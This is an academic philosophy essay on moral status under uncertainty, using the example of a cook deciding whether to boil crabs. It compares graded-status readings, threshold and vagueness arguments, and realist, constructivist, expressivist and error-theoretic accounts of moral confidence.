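A constructivist could have a different reason for making moral status depend on evidence. Agents choosing principles to live by might want ones they could apply, and so might agree that any animal with more than a 0.05 chance of feeling pain has moral status. They might equally well choose sentientism, together with a rule for acting under uncertainty. If they chose the first principle, and their choice determined what moral status is, constructivism would explain why a crab's status depends on the evidence. The original argument instead tried to infer constructivism from the claim that status depends on evidence.

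## Graded status and indeterminate sentience

Someone who claims that a crab has "a moral status of 0.3", where 1 is the full status of an ordinary human, could mean any of four things. Most of the accounts so far treat the 0.3 as a probability.

- There is a 0.3 chance that the crab has full status and a 0.7 chance that it has none.
- The crab certainly has moral status, but a lower degree of it, so its pain counts for three tenths as much as the same pain in a human.
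- The crab certainly has the feature that grounds moral status, but a lower degree of that feature. For example, it might be only dimly sentient.
- There is no fact as to whether the crab has moral status, because it is a borderline case, like a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

A chance of status is easy to confuse with a degree of status because we multiply by 0.3 in both cases, as in Sebo's expected value principle. The strong evidence-relative view turns the chance that the crab is sentient into a degree of status.

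A degree of sentience is different again. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say we don't know whether consciousness comes in degrees. Even if we knew that a crab was sentient to degree 0.3, we would still need a moral principle to work out how much status that gives it.

If there is no fact about the crab's status, it is hard to see what the number could mean. It might mean that three in ten of the acceptable ways of making "sentient" precise would include the crab. But nobody knows how to count those ways, so the figure is probably best left out.

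### Ten crabs

Suppose a fire breaks out in the kitchen, and the cook can save either three dogs or a tank of ten crabs. Each dog certainly has full status, and death is equally bad for every being with that status. The crabs belong to one species, so either all of them feel pain or none do.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that all ten crabs have full status, and otherwise none do. Saving the crabs then saves three moral patients on average, the same as saving the three dogs. A cook who wants to be sure of doing some good will save the dogs, while a cook who most wants to avoid a disaster will save the crabs, because leaving them risks ten deaths that matter and leaving the dogs means exactly three. But if each crab certainly has a status of 0.3, the crabs have a combined weight of three, and the cook's attitude to risk makes no difference.

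If the crabs came from ten unrelated species, each with an independent 0.3 chance of mattering, the expected number that mattered would still be three. But the chance that none of them mattered would fall from 70 per cent to 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3 per cent. A cook who wanted to be sure of doing some good would then have much less reason to prefer the dogs.

The value of research also depends on the reading. In the earlier example, the 0.3 was a chance, and a perfect test for pain was worth up to 3.5 units per crab, or 35 for all ten. If the crabs certainly have a status of 0.3, boiling each one unstunned does 0.3 × 100 = 30 units of harm, and the cook can't learn anything she needs to know from the test.

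Suppose the cook boils the crabs without stunning them. If the 0.3 was a chance, later research may show that she wronged ten moral patients or none. If it was a degree of status, she already knew how much harm she was doing. If there is no fact about the crabs' status, it is unclear what she should feel. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, observes that moral indeterminacy can cause anguish before a decision and leave us unsettled afterwards about which attitudes are appropriate. The problem would be more pressing where the one affected could accept an apology, as with a surgeon who learned that there was no fact about whether his patient had been conscious.

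| What 0.3 means | Moral weight of the ten crabs | Value of a perfect test | How the cook should feel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chance of full status | 10 or 0, and 3 on average | Up to 35 | Depends on what she later learns |
| A lower degree of status | 3 | 0 | Regret for a harm she knew about |
| A lower degree of sentience | 10, 3 or 0, depending on the moral principle | 0 if she already knows the degree | Depends on the moral principle |
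| No fact about status | No fact as to whether it is 10 or 0 | 0, unless she wants to learn that there is no fact | Unclear |

### Kagan's hierarchy and equal consideration

Many people think that animals matter, but less than humans do. Shelly Kagan defends a systematic version of this view. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, explains that for Kagan, a being has some moral status if it can feel pleasure and pain or has preferences about how its life goes. How much status it has depends on how developed its psychological capacities are. If it already has some status, capacities that it will develop or could have had also raise that status somewhat. For example, a sentient baby has somewhat higher status because it will later be able to read novels.

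Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration rules out degrees of moral status. If a pig and a human have exactly similar interests at stake, those interests count equally.

Boiling a crab may be less bad than boiling a human even if we give their interests equal consideration. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates how good or bad an animal's life can be from how much its welfare matters. Suppose being boiled would cause a human 100 units of pain and a crab only 30, because the crab's experience is fainter. Singer would count the crab's pain as 30. If the crab also has a moral status of 0.3, a follower of Kagan would count its pain as 0.3 × 30 = 9. Anyone who makes both reductions needs a separate reason for each, or she will discount the crab's pain twice because the crab is simple.

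Kagan's main argument for giving animals a lower moral status than humans is that it avoids a problem about distribution. Egalitarians want to reduce differences in well-being, and most animals have far less well-being than most humans. If animals had the same moral status as humans, egalitarians would have to spend most of our resources on animals, which Kagan considers absurd. He thinks the same problem arises for people who give priority to the worst off, who want everyone to have enough, or who want everyone to get what they deserve.

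Ouyang replies that our sense of absurdity is probably biased. An ancient emperor would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Humans have even more power over animals, and animals can't organise a revolt to change our minds. This is a good reason not to rely on the intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false.

Kagan's view also seems to imply that adults with better memories have a higher moral status than other adults. He suggests that these differences in status may be too small to matter in practice, but admits that most people think there are none. He also suggests that moral rules should suit agents with our limited knowledge and motivation, and so should recognise a few broad levels of status. This brings back the problem of where one level ends and the next begins.

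### Arbitrary thresholds

Suppose we could measure a capacity such as autonomy on a scale, and a being needed a score of 5 for the higher level of moral status. A being with a score of 4.9 would not qualify, although the gap between 4.9 and 5 seems far too small to explain the difference in status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) argues that every theory of moral status faces this objection.

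The usual reply is that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall people, and that this is harmless. The paper's objection is that a vague zone has edges too. If the zone runs from 4 to 6, we can ask why a being at 3.9 falls outside it. And vagueness may be harmless in a parent's instruction to come in when it gets dark, but not in a threshold that determines whose interests count.

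Some sharp lines have explanations. Laws of nature explain why water freezes at a certain temperature, and a school's rules explain why a student with a certain mark fails. According to the paper, neither kind of explanation works for moral status, because no law of nature sets the threshold and a convention could just as easily exclude disabled people.

One could avoid a threshold by letting any degree of autonomy confer moral status. But Richard Arneson imagines a being that makes only three choices in its life, one per decade, each time to have lunch now. If any autonomy is enough for full status, this being is our equal. If status rises with autonomy instead, some human adults have a higher status than others.

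The paper proposes keeping thresholds but making them matter less. A being just above the threshold should have only a slightly higher status than one just below it, and any large difference in status should come mainly from how far beings are from the threshold. Suppose a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10, with the threshold at 5. The child's status should then be only slightly higher than the dolphin's. If adults and children have equal status, an adult's status is also only slightly higher than the dolphin's. So we can't hold both that all persons are equal and that persons matter far more than all other animals.

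This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both claims, but making the step smaller doesn't explain why it falls where it does. A small step at exactly 5 is as arbitrary as a large one, even if less depends on it. The paper also calls a threshold arbitrary when we lack a good enough reason to put it in one place rather than another. A realist can reply that there may be a reason we haven't found, or that the correct principle is basic and has no further explanation.

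Realists can accept any of these views about degrees. Each view proposes a normative principle that links a being's capacities to its status. Status rises with capacity on Kagan's principle, is the same for every sentient being on Singer's, and jumps at a certain point on a threshold view. Realists claim that the correct principle, whichever it is, holds independently of anyone's stance. A property can come in degrees without being invented by people, as mass does.

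A threshold may look more like a human creation than a gradual rise does, because people choose thresholds such as pass marks and voting ages. But this resemblance would support constructivism only if nothing but a choice could explain where the threshold lies.

### Kammerer's argument from indeterminacy

Even a clear principle about moral status may give no answer if there is no fact about whether a being is sentient. Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* uses this possibility to argue against basing moral status on sentience. In this debate, "sentience" means the capacity for any conscious experience. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* states the argument roughly as follows.

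1. For many kinds of being, there is no fact as to whether they are sentient.
2. If sentientism is true, there is then no fact as to whether those beings have moral status.
3. But there is nearly always a fact as to whether a being has moral status.
4. So sentientism is false.

To support the first premise, Kammerer assumes that the mind consists entirely of material processes. When we attend to our own pain, it doesn't seem to be a material process, so introspection must partly mislead us. Nothing in the brain exactly fits our introspective judgements about consciousness, so the word "conscious" must refer to whatever process fits them best. That process might be global broadcasting, which makes information available to many parts of the brain at once.

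Other animals have processes that resemble ours in some ways and not in others. We can't tell by introspection whether a crab's processes are similar enough to count as conscious, and the crab presumably makes no introspective judgements. Kammerer concludes that even complete knowledge of the animal's brain wouldn't settle some of these cases, and that only a "semantic decision" could.

Birch (2022) distinguishes mild from radical indeterminacy. Indeterminacy is mild when it concerns borderline cases of a brain structure that consciousness requires, such as a cortex whose layers were just beginning to form. Such cases probably existed, because evolution is gradual. Indeterminacy is radical if consciousness in humans correlates with both a neural property that only mammals have and a more general function that many animals share, and nothing determines which of the two "conscious" refers to.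 There may then be no fact about whether birds, fish, insects and octopuses are conscious.

Birch thinks this problem arises on type-B materialism, a popular form of materialism. On this view, consciousness is physical, but our concept of it is so unlike our physical concepts that we couldn't work out one from the other. The concept therefore does little to help us choose between the neural property and the general function.

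Dung replies that physicalists can reject type-B materialism. Under the alternative, type-A materialism, our concept of consciousness works more like our other concepts. We associate consciousness with certain abilities and kinds of brain, and perhaps believe that a machine that merely looked up its answers in a table would not be conscious. Such beliefs can help determine what "consciousness" refers to, as "clear, odourless liquid" helps determine what "water" refers to. Dung expects some borderline cases to remain, but only rarely.

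He adds that moral status can share this moderate indeterminacy, because morality has borderline cases anyway. Suppose you ought to give $10 a month to charity, but have no duty to give a million. It is hard to believe that your duty ends at an exact cent. Other grounds of moral status, such as preferences or rationality, also have borderline cases if physicalism is true, so giving up sentientism would not avoid the problem.

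The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. Dung argues that type-B materialism conflicts with two claims that are harder to give up, that sentience matters and that moral status is mostly determinate. This doesn't show that type-B materialism is false, and a philosopher who is already confident of it may prefer to give up one of those claims.

She could, for example, reject the third premise. Kammerer defends it by arguing that indeterminate status would make some moral decisions arbitrary, but he concedes that some anti-realists may accept this. Realists can accept such arbitrariness too, because their belief that the basic moral truths don't depend on anyone's stance doesn't commit them to thinking that every moral question has an answer. Similarly, a geographer can be a realist about mountains without thinking that each one begins at an exact point.

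### Where the vagueness could lie

Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* describes a zygote that develops in an artificial incubator until it can survive on its own. At some stage we begin to give it a higher moral status than a cat. Is there a particular millisecond at which it gains that status?

Some philosophers would say that there is such a millisecond, but that we can't know which one it is. On this view, a borderline crab also either has moral status or lacks it, so the cook faces a chance that it has moral status after all, and no research could remove that uncertainty.

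Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, argues that hidden boundaries between right and wrong are implausible. He imagines a therapist who leaves his family on a Saturday to help a desperate patient. Staying with the patient for an hour is clearly permissible, but staying for eight is clearly wrong. If the hidden boundary is at four hours, staying a nanosecond longer is wrong for a reason that even a perfect reasoner might be unable to discover. Constantinescu doubts that such reasons can exist. He also thinks that two acts can't differ greatly morally unless their natural properties also differ greatly.

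This last principle seems too strong. A single vote can decide who becomes president, and staying a nanosecond too long may be only very slightly wrong. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) also defends hidden lines against several recent objections. But hidden lines are harder to accept for moral status if crossing one takes a being from not mattering at all to mattering as much as we do.

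A realist could instead say that the indeterminacy comes from our words. Nobody has decided exactly how few hairs make a man bald, so "he is bald" may be neither true nor false of some men. Perhaps nobody has decided exactly what "moral status" covers either.

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that this won't work for a robust realist. She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them surveys of how their community uses the word "permissible". They study the data all night and are relieved to find that the word applies. This seems an absurd way to settle a moral question, though it would be a sensible way to settle whether someone is bald.

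It would be odd if surveys of a community's usage could tell us where the borderline cases begin, even if they couldn't settle the borderline cases themselves, which that usage leaves open. The realist could say that small changes in usage don't affect what moral words refer to, but she must then explain why those words are vague. Schoenfield argues that the available explanations either fail or imply that morality itself is vague.

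A similar problem arises if the vague word is "sentient", since a cook can't find out whether crabs matter by asking how her neighbours use that word. A realist could answer that morality doesn't depend on which property the word picks out. Even if it is indeterminate whether "sentient" refers to the mammalian neural property or the more general function, it might still be a fact that the general function is what matters. Crabs that had that function would then have moral status, even if there were no fact about whether they were sentient.

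It is hard to explain why that function should matter. We thought pain mattered because of how it feels. Kammerer argues that if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we should also trust it less about whether pain is bad.

Schoenfield concludes that if robust realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness is in the moral facts. It would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She finds this acceptable, but allows that people who can't make sense of vague facts may take her argument as a reason to reject robust realism.

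Constantinescu uses this point against non-naturalists, who think that moral properties are unlike natural properties and can't be reduced to them. He argues that if moral properties are sharp, non-naturalists face hidden lines or something equally strange. If moral properties are vague, he considers two accounts of their vagueness. The first is that a vague property covers a range of exact ones, as blue covers many exact shades. Moral status might then be equivalent to a long list of exact natural properties, which would make it look reducible. The second, which he takes from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, is that the clear cases are independent of us but speakers' judgements help to settle the borderline ones. Constantinescu compares this second account to constructivism.

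Constantinescu's dilemma doesn't threaten every kind of realism. A naturalist, who thinks that moral properties are natural ones, can accept that moral status covers a vague range, as blue does. Non-naturalists can also reply that the exact properties on the list are themselves moral, though he thinks this leads back to the problems with sharp properties.

### Filling a gap by decision

Suppose researchers have collected all the evidence about crabs, and there is still no fact about whether crabs have moral status. If a community then decides that they do, is this a limited form of constructivism?

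If a community only decides how to use the word "sentient", its decision doesn't turn moral realism into constructivism. Astronomers didn't change Pluto when they stopped calling it a planet. Similarly, a community could extend the word "sentient" to crabs without changing what anyone owes them.

The community might instead take on new duties. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang defines normative powers as capacities to create reasons by willing or by say-so, as when we make a promise. Dougherty suggests that we can use such powers to resolve moral indeterminacy, by placing obligations on ourselves and waiving our claims against others. He thinks we can do this by explicit agreement or by implicitly endorsing a convention, but within important limits.

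Only half of this method can be used with crabs. Cooks can promise one another to stun crabs, but crabs can't waive any claims they may have. A cook who breaks her promise wrongs the other cooks, so the promise gives her a duty about crabs without giving the crabs moral status.

On a more ambitious view, the decision makes it true that crabs matter for their own sake. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, discusses Henry Richardson's view that the moral community can help determine which actions are right where valid norms leave this indeterminate. Cruft reports that Richardson allows that there could also be a substantial moral core that nobody created. If the community's acceptance makes its decisions true, this view is constructivist about the indeterminate cases and compatible with realism about the core.

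But a realist can also explain why a community's decision binds people when morality leaves a question open. She may think that people ought to follow fair decisions in such cases, and that this principle holds whatever anyone thinks of it. People can decide which side of the road to drive on without creating the duty not to endanger others. Filling a gap is constructivist only if the decision's authority comes from the community's stance.

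On either explanation, a community can settle very little this way. Ignorance doesn't create a gap, because there may still be a fact that the community hasn't discovered. If there is a 0.3 chance that crabs feel pain, its decision about them may therefore be wrong. A community also can't decide for itself where the gaps are, because it could then put foreigners and infants in one and vote to exclude them. And it must treat like cases alike, so it can't protect five of the ten crabs and boil the other five.

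The hardest obstacle to settling moral status by decision is that moral status gives reasons to every moral agent. Suppose one town decides that crabs matter and the next town decides that they don't. A crab that crossed from the first town into the second would lose its status, and neither decision would give a visiting Martian a reason to spare it. Each town can give crabs a local standing that binds its own cooks, but moral status would require a decision that bound everyone.

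## Uncertain status under rival metaethical views

The cook may doubt more than whether crabs feel pain. She may also doubt whether feeling pain is enough to give a crab moral status, which in Sebo's terms is a moral question and not an empirical one. If she is 80 per cent confident that feeling pain gives a being moral status, the chance that the crab has moral status is

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The 0.3 is a factual probability and the 0.8 a moral one. Multiplying them assumes that they are independent, meaning that learning that crabs feel pain would not change the cook's confidence in the moral principle. But it might, because if crabs feel pain, insects may too, and she might start to doubt the principle when she realises how many animals would then have moral status. If her confidence would fall to 0.6, the right product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

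The sum also leaves out any moral status the crab might have for reasons other than feeling pain. This doesn't change the total if she gives the remaining 0.2 to a Kantian view that requires autonomy, which crabs presumably lack. But if she gives it to the view that being alive is enough, the crab has moral status on that view whether or not it feels anything, and the total rises to 0.24 + 0.2 = 0.44.

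Sepielli (2018) uses the name "moral uncertaintism" for the view that we should treat moral uncertainty more or less as we treat factual uncertainty. An uncertaintist cook would replace the 0.3 in her earlier calculation with 0.24. The expected loss is then 24 if she boils the crab at once, 1 + 0.24 × 8 = 2.92 if she chills it first, and 5 if she stuns it, so she still ought to chill it. Brian Weatherson objects that someone who follows such a rule cares about doing right as such, when she should care about the crab. Sepielli (2016) defends uncertaintism against this objection in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*. If Weatherson is right, the cook's moral doubts don't affect what she ought to do. She ought to chill the crab if its pain would matter, and may boil it at once if it wouldn't.

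Almost every metaethical view can accept the factual chance as it stands, because "crabs feel pain" is not a moral claim. The views disagree about what the moral chance is a chance of, whether everyone could be wrong about the crab even with the best possible evidence, and what new evidence changes. Having the best possible evidence here means knowing all the non-moral facts and making no mistakes in reasoning.

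### Realism and the price of being wrong

For a realist, the moral chance is the chance that a principle is true, where its truth doesn't depend on anyone's stance. The cook is much like a mathematician who is 80 per cent confident of a conjecture. Everyone could be wrong about the crab even with the best evidence. If a study raises the factual chance to 0.8, the product rises to 0.64, but the crab's moral status does not change.

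On this view, it is hard to see how anyone could come to know the principle. Experiments with shocks and shells can change the 0.3, but they can't show whether pain matters. If evolution and upbringing would have given us the same moral convictions whatever the moral facts were, the strength of those convictions is poor evidence about the facts. A realist can answer that we learn moral principles by thinking about cases, as Chalmers does with his Vulcans, and that we seem to know some mathematics without experiments too. This reply is reasonable, but the realist still has to explain why thinking about cases should lead us towards facts that don't depend on what we think.

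Naturalists can partly explain uncertainty about moral status. If moral status is a natural property, we can study it as we study other natural properties. But a cook who wonders whether moral status is the capacity to suffer or the capacity for autonomy can't settle this by studying either capacity, because her doubt is about which one to study.

### Arruda's two requirements

The way people disagree about moral status might also support naturalism. Arruda's *Why Moral Status Matters for Metaethics* (2019) argues that any metaethical view must explain moral status without relying on its own metaethical claims, such as the claim that there are mind-independent facts about status. The explanation must also be consistent with people's persistent disagreement about what gives a being moral status. Arruda concludes that naturalist realism meets both requirements, but that quasi-realism, Blackburn's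 kind of expressivism, fails the second.

Neutrality is a reasonable requirement because a sentientist and a Kantian can argue about crabs without thinking about metaethics, and an account of moral status that only realists could accept would misdescribe their argument. But the requirement is either very easy to meet or impossible. It is very easy if the account only has to make claims like "Crabs matter because they can suffer", which relies on no metaethical theory and which a quasi-realist can say as readily as a naturalist. It is impossible if the account must also explain why suffering makes a being matter, because a naturalist will eventually appeal to stance-independent facts, and so rely on her own metaethical view.

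Disagreement may be harder for the naturalist to explain. If sentientists use "moral status" to refer to the capacity to suffer, and Kantians use it to refer to autonomy, then "crabs have moral status" could be true when a sentientist says it and false when a Kantian does, and they would no longer be disagreeing. Critics often make this charge of relativism against reductive realists, who identify moral properties with natural ones. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can answer the charge by copying the moves expressivists make, and that the remaining difference between the two views is then unimportant. If naturalists can meet Arruda's requirement only in this way, quasi-realists should be able to meet it too.

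Quasi-realists can readily explain the disagreement as a clash of attitudes. The sentientist is for protecting the crab for its own sake, the Kantian isn't, and a kitchen can't follow both. An opponent could still ask which attitude counts as ascribing moral status, since the two must be talking about the same thing to disagree. One candidate is a readiness to treat a being's good as a reason, for that being's sake. This seems neutral enough, because the Kantian has the same attitude towards autonomous beings. The demand for an explanation of disagreement is therefore fair, but it doesn't clearly favour naturalism.

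### Status as something that calls for a response

Some philosophers treat moral properties rather like colours. On one account of colour, a tomato is red if it would look red to normal viewers in ordinary light. On a response-dependent account of moral status, the crab has moral status if suitable people who knew all about it would respond with concern for its own sake. The cook's 0.8 is then her confidence that such people would respond this way to a creature in pain.

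LeBar argues in *Response-Dependent Realism* that response-dependent theories are realist in a modest sense, which requires only that moral judgements can be true. They are not realist in the robust sense, but LeBar thinks they have considerable resources for meeting robust realism's challenges, and that the two positions may be closer than they seem.

If everyone's eyes changed overnight so that tomatoes looked grey, we might still call tomatoes red, because they would look red to viewers as we are now. A response-dependent theorist could similarly define moral status by the responses of people with our present sensibilities. Crabs would then keep their status even if everyone stopped caring about them. This gives her much of what a robust realist wants, but the realist will also insist that suitable people could respond to the crab without any fault and still be wrong about it, which she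 can't allow.

This depends on who counts as suitable, and Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, identifies a problem with specifying that. A theorist who insists on one description, such as "clever and fully informed", seems to exclude people who admire other traits from making moral judgements. If she leaves the description open, she has to explain what makes a trait relevant. Lenman thinks non-cognitivists, who take moral judgements to be attitudes more like desires than beliefs, can explain this easily. They can say that a trait is relevant for a speaker if she wants to be guided by someone who has it.

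The gap matters for crabs because the coherent gourmet may be clever and fully informed and still feel nothing for the crabs he eats. One could call him unsuitable for failing to see that pain matters, but the account would then assume the principle it was supposed to explain.

### When a procedure gives no answer

For constructivists, the moral chance concerns the result of reasoning that perhaps nobody has carried out. The cook is 80 per cent confident that suitable agents would settle on a principle that protects any being that feels pain. On Korsgaard's version, the cook is unsure what valuing anything commits her to, and on Street's, she is unsure what her own values imply. Every actual person could be wrong about this, though agents who knew the facts and reasoned faultlessly could not be. New evidence about crabs normally affects only the cook's estimate.

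Constructivists also have to consider that the reasoning might yield no result, a possibility the 0.8 obscures. Two groups of agents might both reason without fault and reach different principles. The cook might give a 0.6 chance to a result that protects beings that feel pain, a 0.1 chance to one that excludes them and a 0.3 chance to no result. Given a 0.3 chance that the crab feels pain, the chance that it has moral status is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The chance that it feels pain and the procedure leaves its status open is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

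A constructivist could say that in this second case there is no fact about the crab's status, as in borderline cases of sentience. Or she could say that a being matters only if the procedure implies that it does, so the crab doesn't matter if the procedure leaves its status open. Scanlon's test for wrongness seems to work this way. Boiling crabs isn't wrong if even one set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. That rule is harsh on creatures that can't reject anything, and a constructivist would need a reason to prefer it to the opposite rule, which protects a being until the procedure excludes it.

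Realists can accept gaps in the moral facts too, but when reasoning cannot settle a question, a realist can say that it still has an answer we don't know, whereas a constructivist has to say that it has no answer.

### Smith's problem for expressivists

Expressivists explain moral judgement in terms of attitudes, so they can't begin by saying that the cook's 0.8 measures her confidence in a moral fact. They still have to explain what it does measure. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note in *Metaethical Implications* that even non-cognitivists generally agree that a metaethical theory should explain fundamental moral uncertainty rather than explain it away.

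Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) showed why this is difficult. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how sure we are of them), importance (how much we think is at stake) and robustness (how well our confidence stands up to new information). Desires seem to vary only in strength and in stability over time. Stability can represent robustness, but then only strength is left to represent both certitude and importance.

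The strength of a desire can't represent both how sure someone is that something matters and how much they think it would matter. Suppose one cook, Ann, is 80 per cent sure that a crab's pain matters, but would give it a weight of only 10 if it does. Another cook, Ben, is only 10 per cent sure, but would give it a weight of 80. The expected weight is 8 for both (0.8 × 10 = 0.1 × 80), so their desires to spare the crab might be equally strong. Yet they disagree about how likely the pain is to matter and how much it would matter, and a conclusive argument that it matters would raise Ben's expected weight to 80 but Ann's only to 10.

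Lenman's solution appeals to an improved version of oneself, perhaps cleverer and better informed. Ann is fairly confident that her improved self would want her to spare crabs, but thinks this desire would be weak. Ben thinks his improved self probably wouldn't care, but would care intensely if he did. Certitude is then ordinary confidence about what one's improved self would want, and importance is how strongly that self would want it. Lenman claims only that this account has enough structure to answer Smith, not that it is the best one available to a non-cognitivist.

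In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) gives non-cognitivists the two dimensions that Smith said they lacked, certitude and importance. He uses an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls "being for". On this account, to think that boiling crabs is wrong is to be for blaming people who do it. The strength of the attitude represents certitude, and the severity of the blame represents importance. The two can vary independently, since Ann can be strongly for mild blame while Ben is weakly for severe blame.

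Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, raise several objections to this choice of dimensions. Depression tends to weaken all of a person's motivating attitudes, so a depressed cook may be less strongly for blaming anyone. But she need not be any less sure that crab pain matters, just as she isn't less sure that 2 + 2 = 4. People can also be for praising or blaming something for reasons irrelevant to whether it is right. If a demon threatens to torture a man's family unless he is for praising some practice, the man has an excellent reason to be for praising it, but the threat gives him no reason to think that the practice is right.

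They also doubt that "being for" has a natural maximum. Certainty has one, but however much we want something, we could want it more. Sepielli sets the maximum by requiring everyone to be fully for *either blaming or not blaming*. A cook who is strongly but not fully for blaming people who boil crabs must be even more strongly for *either blaming or not blaming* them. This is very odd, because she will do one or the other no matter what she wants.

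The problem of scale affects the calculation 0.3 × 0.8. The 0.3 is a degree of belief, but on Sepielli's account the 0.8 is a degree of something else. Bykvist and Olson doubt that we can compare the two kinds of degree at all, even if both run from 0 to 1. If they are right, multiplying the two numbers makes no sense.

Other expressivists have tried to close this gap. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, recognises that moral confidence seems to obey the same rules of probability as other confidence, and proposes that it consists in the degree to which someone plans to adopt attitudes such as blame. Makins, in *Attitudinal ambivalence*, appeals to conflict between attitudes instead of their strength. A cook who both cares about the crab and dismisses it is ambivalent, and her ambivalence plays the role of doubt. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* reports Ridge's view that quasi-realists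 can say exactly what their opponents say about certitude. Smith's original objection no longer looks decisive, but expressivists who want to use the product 0.24 have to show that their degrees behave like probabilities, which takes more than a scale from 0 to 1.

### Doubting one's deepest values

A related difficulty is how to explain the thought "I believe that crab pain matters, but I might be mistaken". Realists can take this at face value. Blackburn explains it by the traits a person admires in a judge, such as being well informed, sensitive and imaginative. On his account, when the cook worries that she is mistaken, she worries that she would change her mind if she had more of these traits.

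Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this explanation fails for a person's deepest values. Egan calls a moral belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up. If the gourmet's belief that crab pain doesn't matter is stable, the cook can still think he is wrong, because she doesn't share his standards for improvement. But if her own opposite belief is stable, then on Blackburn's account she can't think that it might be wrong. Expressivism would then seem to guarantee that she can't make an error that other people can, and she would have to admit that any other expressivist could claim the same guarantee.

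In *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, Warenski describes a man who gradually becomes indifferent to animal suffering. He knows that torturing animals hurts them, but on reflection he accepts principles that permit it, and he may even think his new outlook is better than his old one. We would say that his values had deteriorated, but on Blackburn's account it is unclear how he could coherently ask himself whether they had, once his new values passed all of his own tests.

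Blackburn replies that Egan confuses an actual improvement with a change that the believer would *regard* as one. A belief could survive every such change and still need improving. This reply seems correct, but Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, finds it incomplete because Blackburn never says precisely what state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses. Beddor adds that if replacing a false belief with a true one automatically counts as an improvement, Blackburn is explaining error in terms of avoiding error.

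Ridge himself answers that Egan slides from "would" to "could". On Ridge's account, to say that something might be so is roughly to say that acceptable standards of evidence permit believing it. The cook can think both that she would keep her concern for crabs through every improvement and that acceptable standards would permit her to drop it.

Beddor's answer is simpler. When the cook says "I might be mistaken", she expresses some degree of confidence that crab pain doesn't matter. She can have this confidence even supposing that her concern would survive every improvement, so "my concern would survive, but it might still be mistaken" is coherent. This answer is attractive because "might" works the same way in moral claims as in weather forecasts. But it solves Egan's problem only if expressivists can first solve Smith's, which requires making sense of degrees of moral confidence.

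Bex-Priestley's *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* accepts that if expressivism is true, nobody can coherently believe that she might be fundamentally mistaken, but denies that this is as bad as Egan supposes. In practice the cook can rarely be sure that a belief is stable, so she will have plenty of room for ordinary doubt. Still, the concession means that expressivism differs from realism about fundamental error, a difference quasi-realists hoped to avoid.

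### Saying that crabs would matter anyway

Quasi-realists also want to deny that the crab matters *because* we care about it. Blackburn takes "it matters because we care" to mean "it wouldn't matter if we didn't care", and he rejects that on moral grounds, as he rejects the parallel claim about kicking dogs.

Berker (2020) points out in *Quasi-Dependence* that these two claims are not equivalent. If utilitarianism is true, an act that maximizes happiness would not be required if it didn't maximize happiness, and it would not maximize happiness if it weren't required. These conditionals hold in both directions, but "because" holds in only one, since the act is required because it maximizes happiness and not the other way round. So Blackburn has explained what it means for wrongness to vary with our attitudes, but not what it means for wrongness to depend on them, or on anything else.

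Berker proposes a remedy on the quasi-realist's behalf. Attitudes rest on other states of mind, as when someone dislikes a politician because they think he is a liar. Berker suggests that "kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them" expresses disapproval of kicking dogs that rests on a belief that it hurts them. The claim about what makes the act wrong therefore expresses how the speaker's disapproval depends on that belief.

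In the cook's case, "the crab matters because it can feel pain" would express concern that rests on a belief that the crab can feel pain, while "the crab matters because I care about it" would express concern that rests on a belief that she cares about it. She can sincerely say the first and reject the second because her concern doesn't rest on any belief about herself. If someone suggests that our love of animals makes pain relevant, the quasi-realist can similarly reply that her practice of basing concern on pain doesn't itself rest on a belief that she loves animals.

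This is an advance on Blackburn's account, and it explains why expressivists needn't accept that morality depends on attitudes merely because moral judgements express them. But half of the Euthyphro question remains. Quasi-realists want to deny that kicking dogs is wrong because they disapprove of it, and also to say that they disapprove of it because it is wrong. If only mental states can be the basis of an attitude, the second claim must mean that they disapprove because they believe it is wrong. On a standard expressivist account, believing that it is wrong just is disapproving of it, so they would be saying that they disapprove because they disapprove. An expressivist can try allowing facts or propositions as the basis of attitudes, but she then has to explain how "kicking dogs is wrong" can be such a basis without treating wrongness as something already there to respond to.

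Warenski raises a more general doubt. When the cook says that crab pain matters whatever anyone feels, she relies on a basic principle against causing needless pain, and expressivists hold that accepting this principle is itself an attitude. So her verdict on the crab doesn't change with her moods, but it still depends on her settled commitments. A quasi-realist will answer that her *judgement* depends on those commitments but the crab's status doesn't. To reject this answer, a critic has to step outside moral talk and ask what exists apart from anyone's commitments. Quasi-realists think this question has no further moral content, while realists think it is the one that matters.

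### No fact about what matters

An error theorist thinks that "feeling pain gives a being moral status" is untrue, like all other moral claims. She therefore replaces the 0.8 with 0, and the crab's chance of having moral status becomes 0.3 × 0 = 0. Evidence about crabs can change how likely she thinks they are to feel pain, but the chance that they have moral status stays at 0.

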